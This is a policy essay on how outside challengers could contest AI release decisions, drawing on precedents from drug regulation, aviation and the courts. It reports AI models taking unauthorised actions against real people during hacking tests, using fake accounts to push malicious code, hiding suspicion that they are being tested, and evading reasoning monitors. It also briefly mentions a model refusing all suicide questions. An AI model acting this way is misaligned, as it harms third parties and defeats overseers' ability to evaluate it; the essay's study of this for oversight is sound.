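The FDA did try something similar. In July 1974 it approved the sweetener aspartame, made by G. D. Searle. John Olney, a psychiatrist who had studied the effects of amino acids on animal brains, and James Turner, a consumer lawyer, objected. They gave up their right to a formal hearing on condition that the FDA set up a Public Board of Inquiry, a panel of three outside scientists.

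The board took more than four years to meet. FDA records show that the objectors agreed to the plan in November 1975. The next month, the agency suspended its approval of aspartame because it had found problems with some of Searle's studies. Auditors eventually reviewed 15 studies and judged them authentic. The board heard three days of testimony in early 1980. According to FDA's *Aspartame; Commissioner's Final Decision* (1981), Olney, Searle and the agency's own Bureau of Foods had each nominated candidates for the panel.

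In its initial decision in October 1980, the board rejected the claim that aspartame would cause brain damage. But it agreed with Olney that the rat studies had not ruled out brain tumours, and it withdrew approval until more animal tests were done. In July 1981 a new commissioner, Arthur Hull Hayes, accepted the board's finding on brain damage, reversed its finding on tumours and approved aspartame.

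The tumour dispute was largely about how often Searle's strain of rat develops brain tumours without aspartame. The board gave weight to published studies that put the rate below 1%. About 2% of the untreated rats in Searle's studies had tumours, so the board doubted that Searle's studies could show aspartame was safe. Hayes found flaws in the published studies and gave more weight to National Cancer Institute data on rats of the same strain from the same supplier, 2.2% of which had tumours. He concluded that the tumour rate in Searle's untreated rats was normal, so they were the right comparison for the rats that ate aspartame. He found no sign of harm in that comparison. He also said the board had made factual errors when it concluded that tumours appeared earlier in treated rats.

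Hayes gave detailed reasons that others could check. But he drew further support from a Japanese study that arrived after the board had ruled, and he acknowledged that the parties had not critiqued it. UPI (1987) reports that three statisticians on his six-member team thought Searle had not proved aspartame safe. One of them, Satya Dubey, called the tumour data "worrisome". GAO, the investigative arm of Congress, reviewed the approval in 1987. It found that the FDA had adequately followed its process and found no evidence of pressure on Hayes.

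The law required Searle to show a "reasonable certainty" of safety, so a result in what the FDA called the "grey area" should have meant no approval. The board and the commissioner applied the same rule but disagreed about whether the data fell in that area. The hearing usefully narrowed a broad fear about the sweetener to a testable question about its effects in rats. It was less good at answering that question, and the board's unanimous finding did not bind the commissioner, who made the final decision.

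Later research has not clearly settled who was right. In 2023 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified aspartame as possibly carcinogenic, based on limited evidence, while a separate expert committee left the acceptable daily intake unchanged. Regulators still allow aspartame.

The FDA held one other such board in this period, on the contraceptive Depo-Provera. ACUS, the federal body that studies administrative procedure, noted complaints that the boards cost too much for the advice they gave. But according to a study it commissioned, much of the cost and delay came from unforeseen management problems that the FDA could fix, and ACUS favoured further experiments with this kind of hearing.

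### A model that changes before anyone can rule

Developers can change an AI model or its safeguards in weeks, whereas aspartame was the same chemical in 1981 as in 1974. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones, but a ruling on the old ones would not settle whether that is true. According to OpenAI's safety report, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the company changed which high-risk requests GPT-6.2 would refuse after finding that the model had become easier to jailbreak.

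A tribunal could limit how long its findings last. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends that a safety case explain what behaviour would make it invalid. An approval could likewise lapse if the model showed such behaviour, though someone would have to watch for it after release.

The nuclear regulator expects a typical contested hearing to take 11 months or more, but outside testers of AI models have much less time. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the newsletter writer miclchen used an AI model to collect published testing periods and spot-checked the results. METR's evaluation of GPT-5 in 2025 took three weeks. AISI had eight days with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and three working days with Opus 4.6 the following February. The EU's code of practice considers at least 20 business days appropriate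 for most such evaluations.

Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time. If a hearing had to rule on the day of release, the developer could truthfully say that Apollo had reported no danger. Miclchen's list covers only cases with a published duration, and those may not be typical. But testers also described shrinking deadlines in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Several testers often share one connection to a model and quickly reach its usage limit.

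Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, argues that a badly behaved model could already do harm during training or internal tests. If he is right, a hearing held just before public release would come too late to prevent such harm, however much time it was given.

### Evidence that outsiders can't see or shouldn't publish

The developer holds most of the evidence about its model. A party to a lawsuit can often force an opponent to hand over documents, but most AI testers depend on voluntary access. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that testers have to stay on the companies' "good side".

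A tribunal could count missing evidence against the developer, but some evidence is too dangerous to share widely. To prove that a model can help someone make a biological weapon, a critic may have to show the help it gave. A more convincing demonstration would also be more useful to a terrorist. Hacking tests raise the same problem. Chris Canal of the testing company EquiStamp told Axios that a harder version of one popular test would require unpublished software flaws, which cost $50,000 to $100,000 each. If his company had to disclose those flaws at an open hearing, attackers could use them before anyone fixed the software.

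Repeating a test can also be dangerous. In July 2026 AISI found that models had acted against real people during its hacking tests. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it (AISI, 2026). The attempt caused no real-world harm. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs.

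AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened its controls on internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says most testing could then resume. An opponent checking the original result would need similar precautions, which few advocacy groups could afford.

Closed hearings partly solve the problem of secrecy. Courts and nuclear licensing boards already use them to let approved lawyers and experts argue over secret material under strict conditions. But the public has to trust the participants, who may not include the specialist who would have noticed a flaw.

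### When nobody finds a danger

A clean test result sets only a rough limit on how often a model could fail. If a model passes 1,000 independent tests without a failure, the usual statistical rule puts its failure rate below 3 in 1,000, with 95% confidence. At a million uses a day, that still allows up to 3,000 failures a day. Ruling out a much rarer catastrophe this way would take far more runs than anyone could carry out. An opponent can therefore always say, correctly, that the developer has not proved the danger absent.

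The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. At that rate, only 40 of 1,000 clean tests would come from runs in which the model did not consider this. Excluding the other 960 would raise the upper limit on the failure rate from 0.3% to about 7%. Excluding all of them is extreme, since a model may suspect a test and still behave normally.

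Testers can't rely on models to reveal when they suspect they are being tested. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI tests in which Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. Apollo Research (2026) expects evaluation awareness to become harder to detect as models get better at hiding it. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

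Anthropic examines a model's internal workings for signs that it suspects it is being tested. In 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, its investigators found signs that this awareness had influenced a choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gave almost no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. A critic could argue that the awareness made the model look safer, and Anthropic could argue that the effect was small, but neither could prove their claim from the published figures.

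AISI and Anthropic had a similar disagreement after the July incident. Both found that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they differed over whether the reason was better training or greater awareness of being tested. Both organisations were capable and had studied the incident in detail, so a hearing would probably not have settled the disagreement. A more realistic test might settle it. Researchers have built coding tests that four models from 2025, including GPT-5, could not reliably tell apart from real use, though newer models may be better at telling the difference.

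### What happens to candour

A developer that expects opponents to use its admissions against it has a reason to make fewer of them. In its safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI admits that the model shows more signs of test awareness than its predecessor and, in some tests, is better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. A lawyer preparing for a contested hearing might advise the company to soften both statements.

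The openness of DeepMind's safety case likewise gave its reviewers more to criticise, and they worried about discouraging such openness.

Nobody has measured this effect in AI, but there is a relevant example from aviation. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board, after the crew misunderstood an instruction about their approach. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly hit the same mountain for the same reason. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach other airlines. The US aviation regulator then offered some protection from penalties to people who reported their unintentional mistakes. In 1976 NASA, which had no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports.

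A 2001 Danish law granted confidentiality and protection from punishment to aviation staff who reported incidents. Reports to the country's air traffic control service rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. But the law also made failure to report punishable, so the increase can't be attributed to protection alone.

Evidence from medicine suggests that openness need not lead to more lawsuits. The University of Michigan's health system began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation when it was at fault. Allen Kachalia and colleagues (2010) found that new lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75 a month per 100,000 patient encounters. The study had no comparison group, and malpractice claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan for part of that time.

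These schemes mostly protect people who report mistakes after they happen. They are evidence for giving similar protection to AI company staff who report incidents, but weaker evidence for protecting admissions in a safety case, which a company writes to get its product approved. If opponents could not use a developer's admissions at all, they would lose some of their best evidence. A regulator could instead require developers to disclose certain facts and make omitting one riskier for them than admitting it.

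### Questions that suit a contest, and questions that don't

Contest works fairly well for these questions:

- Did the developer follow its own published framework? Both sides can read the text and argue about what it requires.
- Does the evidence support a particular step in the safety argument? A critic can often find the gap from documents alone.
- Has the developer left a key term undefined, such as "severe harm"? It can't easily deny the omission.
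- Did the developer describe its results accurately? A tribunal can compare public statements with internal records if it has the power to demand them.
- Can someone get past a particular safeguard? A challenger can demonstrate the method, in private if it is dangerous.
- What assumptions does a forecast depend on? Questioning can force an expert to state them.

It works badly for these:

- How likely is a catastrophe? Advocates can argue over estimates but can't supply missing measurements.
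- Did the model behave well because it is safe or because it suspected a test? Both explanations can fit the same results.
- What do most specialists believe? Each side will call the ones who agree with it.
- Is a test result correct? Someone usually has to inspect the test or run it again.
- How strict should the safeguards be? The answer affects many people who are not parties.
- Does a finding about one version apply to the next? The developer may release a new version before the hearing ends.

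## Which forms of challenge suit which parts of a release decision?

Suppose a developer claims that its new model gives novices no substantial help in making a biological weapon, and is therefore safe enough to sell. Someone has to establish what novices achieved with the model in a trial, whether that result supports the claim, and whether the developer ran the tests its own framework requires, and then decide how much help would be too much. Repeating the trial can correct a wrong result, but it can't settle how much risk the public should bear.

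It makes sense to challenge the measurements by repeating them, the argument by writing a counter-case, the developer's compliance by auditing it, and the level of risk by debating it in a public hearing or a legislature. There is some evidence from other fields for each match, but nobody appears to have tried the combination on a frontier model.

### Repeating the measurements

According to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), calling a model "safer than its predecessor" means only that it scored better on tests someone built. Small design choices, such as the order of the answer options or whether questions are multiple-choice, can change the score (Ryan, *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*). An outsider who has the developer's settings can rerun the test and vary such details.

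In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 published psychology experiments. Nearly all the originals had reported a statistically significant effect, but only 36% of the repeats did. A failed repeat doesn't establish which result is right, but it is a reason for a decision-maker not to rely on the original alone.

Repeating a badly designed test produces the same misleading result. If a test counts refusals, for example, a model that refuses every question about suicide will score well while failing people who need help. Critics therefore need a say in the design. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that AI companies agree on shared methods and co-sign the results. It cites Euro NCAP, a voluntary program that has crash-tested new cars since 1997. But engineers know far more about what happens in a crash than AI researchers know about how a model might cause a catastrophe.

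Opponents can also design a test together and agree beforehand what each result would mean. Psychologists call this adversarial collaboration. In the 1980s Gary Latham and Miriam Erez had reached opposite conclusions about whether people perform better when they help set their own goals. With Edwin Locke as mediator, they ran joint experiments and traced much of the disagreement to differences in how they had instructed participants. Latham had explained the reasons for an assigned goal, while Erez had only told people what the goal was.

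A larger collaboration tested two rival theories of consciousness on 256 people. The results, published in 2025, contradicted parts of both theories, but neither side abandoned its theory. The Forecasting Research Institute tried the method on AI risk in 2023, with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. After about two months of discussion, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was still about 20% in the worried group and 0.12% among the sceptics.

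Latham and Erez succeeded because an experiment could test what they disagreed about. A developer and a biosecurity group could similarly agree that the developer's claim fails if 3 of 20 novices produce a workable plan. No frontier developer is publicly known to have made a release depend on such a test.

### Answering the argument

Even if the trial was sound, a critic might object that its novices had two days and a real attacker would have months. Repeating the trial won't answer this. The critic can set out the objection precisely in a written counter-case, and requiring a written reply means the developer must rebut it, accept it or narrow the claim.

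The best support comes from METR's exchanges with Anthropic. For its March and May 2026 reviews, METR (2026) published versions from before and after the company's revisions, with an appendix that let readers see which objections the company had addressed. Experiments by Elasky and colleagues also suggest that one good written critique can provide most of the benefit of a longer debate.

Anthropic answered METR voluntarily, but American agencies must respond to significant public comments when they make rules. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court suspended an air pollution plan because the agency had probably failed to answer an important objection. A court or regulator would have to enforce a similar duty for AI developers.

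A counter-case also needs a clear claim to attack. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' statements about the risk of losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify or disprove. She would rather have outsiders investigate open questions and publish as much of the evidence as possible, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions and judge the investigators. This is a good reason not to begin with a formal contest over loss of control. The argument is weaker for the biology claim, because a developer can define that claim by what novices achieve in a trial.

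When specialists disagree about an argument, a tribunal can question them together. Australian courts developed this method, which lawyers call "hot-tubbing". The experts first meet without lawyers and write down what they agree and disagree about. At the hearing they sit side by side, answer the judge's questions and question one another.

Most members of an Australian tribunal that evaluated the method in 2005 thought it improved the evidence. Judges, lawyers and experts in a small English pilot also liked it, according to Hazel Genn's 2012 interim evaluation. But the Australian law professor Gary Edmond has pointed out that participants' satisfaction doesn't prove that decisions are more accurate. A confident expert may dominate a hesitant one, and two experts from the same industry may agree on a shared mistake.

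A judge can also get technical help directly. In English shipping cases, experienced mariners sit beside the judge as assessors and advise on seamanship. Since a 2004 appeal ruling, the parties have been able to comment on that advice before the judge relies on it. American judges may appoint their own experts, but in a 1993 survey by Joe Cecil and Thomas Willging, only about a fifth of the federal judges who responded had ever done so. When they had, the outcome nearly always matched the expert's advice. An assessor could explain a model's test results to a board of non-specialists, but might in effect make the decision for them.

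### Auditing the developer's own rules

An auditor can compare what a company promised with what it did. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want auditors also to verify a developer's safety claims and judge its practices against regulations and industry best practice. They propose four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they consider the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception, but nobody yet knows how to achieve that.

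Financial auditing shows the value and limits of the method. Investors rely on audited accounts, but auditors need checking too. The American audit regulator found that in 46% of the audits it inspected in 2023, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The regulator picks riskier audits to inspect, so the overall rate is probably lower.

The law has advanced furthest on the compliance part of the decision, because Illinois requires an audit, but such an audit can't fix a framework that permits too much risk.

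### Deciding how much risk to accept

Britain separated the technical and political questions when it considered mitochondrial donation, a fertility treatment that uses genetic material from three people. From 2011, the fertility regulator had scientists review the evidence on safety and consulted the public about the ethics. Parliament voted in 2015 to allow the treatment. The regulator licensed the first clinic in 2017 and decides whether each patient may have the treatment.

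The process took about six years, so nobody could repeat it for every AI model. A legislature could instead set a general limit, such as how much help with a biological weapon is acceptable, and leave a regulator to apply it. No legislature has set a numerical limit of this kind for frontier models.

Public hearings can inform that choice. In 2008 the US National Research Council reviewed public participation in environmental decisions and concluded that it usually improves them when officials do it well, but can make matters worse when they do it badly. The choice of topics matters too. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, warn that the public won't trust a body that tests only for the dangers companies and security agencies fear and ignores jobs, privacy and inequality.

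### Evidence that only some people may see

Britain introduced special advocates in 1997, mainly for foreign nationals fighting deportation on security grounds. These lawyers have security clearance, see the government's secret evidence and challenge it on the person's behalf. In 2006 an advocate who happened to work on two cases noticed that the government had given contradictory accounts of the same false passport, which neither defendant could have discovered.

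The main weakness is that special advocates can't normally discuss the case with the person they represent once they have seen the secret material. Advocates have also complained that they have little practical ability to call expert witnesses. In 2009 Britain's highest court ruled that people subject to control orders, which restricted terrorism suspects' movements, must know enough about the allegations to give their advocates useful instructions.

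For AI, a cleared advocate could examine a dangerous biology transcript or the evidence Anthropic redacted from METR's November assessment. But an advocate who couldn't ask a biologist about the transcript might not understand its significance, so the advocate's team would need its own cleared scientists. Nguyen and colleagues suggest a related arrangement, with public ratings, confidential findings for the developer and classified details for officials. They want the rules in place before the first classified finding, because secrecy tends to spread when nobody has defined its limits.

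### Five proposals from 2026

Auditing is one of several reforms under discussion. In *Check Before Launch* (2026), a memo for the centre-left think tank Third Way, Sexton calls for mandatory vetting before release. Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, proposes a standards body modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers. De Mooy's procedural tests concern the government's own review. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company has begun giving "embedded evaluators" internal access.

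| Proposal | Who may challenge | What they see | What happens if they are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI auditing (Brundage and colleagues) | Independent auditors | Non-public material, which can include model internals, staff interviews and governance records | The board and executives get the full report; the public may get a shorter one |
| Mandatory vetting (Sexton) | A federal testing body or licensed private verifiers | Enough for an independent evaluation, with advice from agencies that hold classified information | The developer may not release the model |
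| Standards body (Hassabis) | The body's testers, with help from outside auditors | The model, up to 30 days before release | Nothing compulsory at first; later, the developer may not deploy the model in the US |
| Procedural tests (De Mooy) | The developer, against a government decision | The evidence and reasoning, with narrow redactions | The developer gets a path out of the restriction, through an appeal to another authority |
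| Embedded evaluators (Anthropic) | METR and other groups the company chooses | For METR, roughly what the company's own risk assessors see | METR can publish its findings; Anthropic still decides |

These plans offer little to a critic who has a good objection but hasn't been invited to review. De Mooy's appeal process is for developers, and the other plans rely on reviewers whom a company or an official body has already admitted. Hassabis describes no way to object or appeal, even for a developer whose model fails.

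Sexton wants someone to judge, before every launch, whether the model is safe to release. He criticises the proposed FRONTIER Act for not requiring that judgment. Under the bill, a private verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary may then restrict the model. Companies would pay the verifiers that audit them, which could lead verifiers to approve models without real scrutiny. The alternative is the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but Sexton considers its $15 million budget far too small and asks for at least $100 million a year.

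Hassabis's plan has the same financial conflict of interest, since industry would provide most of the funding. Nguyen and colleagues compare this to credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took fees from the companies whose products they rated. They propose letting AI companies pay for shared testing equipment but not for writing the standards. They would also tie funding to guaranteed model access, so that a company couldn't quietly withdraw its money or its model.

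Of the five forms of challenge, only embedded evaluation is already under way at a developer as described here. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal systems, but not to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can demand narrow redactions, which METR may criticise publicly without revealing the redacted content. Newer evaluators, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, have less access and need approval to publish.

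These terms came out of hard bargaining. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, weeks after both had publicly endorsed editorial independence. Anthropic says this does not describe all of its discussions. The company is also paying another evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, though it thinks pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators should see or how they should report.

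### Delay and the advantage of size

Any extra step can keep a model from people who would benefit from it. Sexton, who supports vetting, admits that agencies can take years to act, and cites a sunscreen ingredient that the FDA approved in June 2026 after years of use in Europe and Asia. Anthropic replaced Fable 5 within six months, so a 30-day wait would have taken up about a sixth of that model's time as the company's newest public release. A delay can also reduce safety if defenders have to wait for a model that finds security flaws.

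Review costs are a greater burden for small companies. A $5 million review (an invented figure) is 0.01% of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion a year, and 10% for one that earns $50 million. There is some evidence that regulation can drive small producers out of a market. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues estimated in 2022 that the EU's data protection law caused about a third of the apps on Google's store to disappear and halved the number of new ones.

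That law applied to hobbyists and small app makers, whereas Hassabis would exempt every model below the frontier. That would protect most start-ups, but a newcomer that reached the frontier would have to pass tests first developed in consultation with its established rivals. Training a frontier model is already so expensive that a review may add little to the cost. The wait could still hurt a newcomer more than its rivals, because it has no older product to sell in the meantime.

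### An invented thirty-day contest

Suppose a review board has 30 days to decide on the biology claim.

- **Day 1:** The developer gives approved challengers its safety case, test settings and logs, and publishes a version without dangerous details.
- **Days 2 to 8:** Anyone may file an objection. Forty arrive.
- **Days 9 and 10:** The board filters them and admits three. One says the developer tested a weaker snapshot, another that two days was too short for the novices' trial, and another that the developer skipped a red-team exercise its framework requires. The board refers an objection that no added biological risk is acceptable to the legislature. It rejects the other 36 because they don't identify a faulty step.
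- **Days 11 to 21:** The developer and a challenger run automated tests on the release version, after agreeing what score would defeat the claim. An auditor checks the red-team records.
- **Days 22 to 25:** The developer replies in writing. The tests and records answer two objections. It has no good answer about the length of the trial, so it offers stricter biology filters.
- **Days 26 to 29:** The board approves the model with those filters for six months and writes down its reasons.
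- **Day 30:** The board publishes the decision, along with a dissent from a member who thinks filters can't make up for a weak trial.

The board would reopen the case if someone found a repeatable way past the filters, if the developer loosened its filters, or if a longer trial showed novices doing much better.

The filing stage would probably be the first to overrun its schedule. The outside review of DeepMind's safety case took four person-months, so doing as much in five working days would take about 16 people working full time. METR's March 2026 review of Opus 4.6 was completed within 29 days, but it involved no joint tests and missed the miscounted survey answer. METR's assessment of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating took 11 weeks.

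Eleven days is also short for joint testing. METR says it needed three weeks to evaluate GPT-5, and that two researchers spent another three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring. Automated tests might fit if both sides had the software ready, but a new trial with novices would take too long, so the board could not resolve the strongest objection before its deadline.

The board would then need a rule for unfinished work. De Mooy's default is release, which protects developers from endless review but rewards those that answer slowly. Blocking by default would reward challengers who keep asking for more tests. De Mooy also permits limited deployment and a fixed delay for further evidence, so the board could let selected partners use the model while a longer trial ran. It would also have to define when any time limit starts, which she says nobody did for GPT-5.6.

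Starting the challenge earlier would help more than extending the deadline by a few days. Embedded evaluators can watch a model during training, so they could raise objections months before release and use the 30 days to check what had changed. Uninvited critics would still have only a week, unless the developer published its planned tests and its definition of "substantial help" in advance.

A case can be reopened only if someone notices that the facts have changed. Brundage and colleagues propose that an audit's conclusions lapse automatically when a key assumption fails, and that continuous monitoring be used to detect such failures. The developer would often be the first to know that its filters had failed, so the board would need to require prompt reports and run some checks itself.
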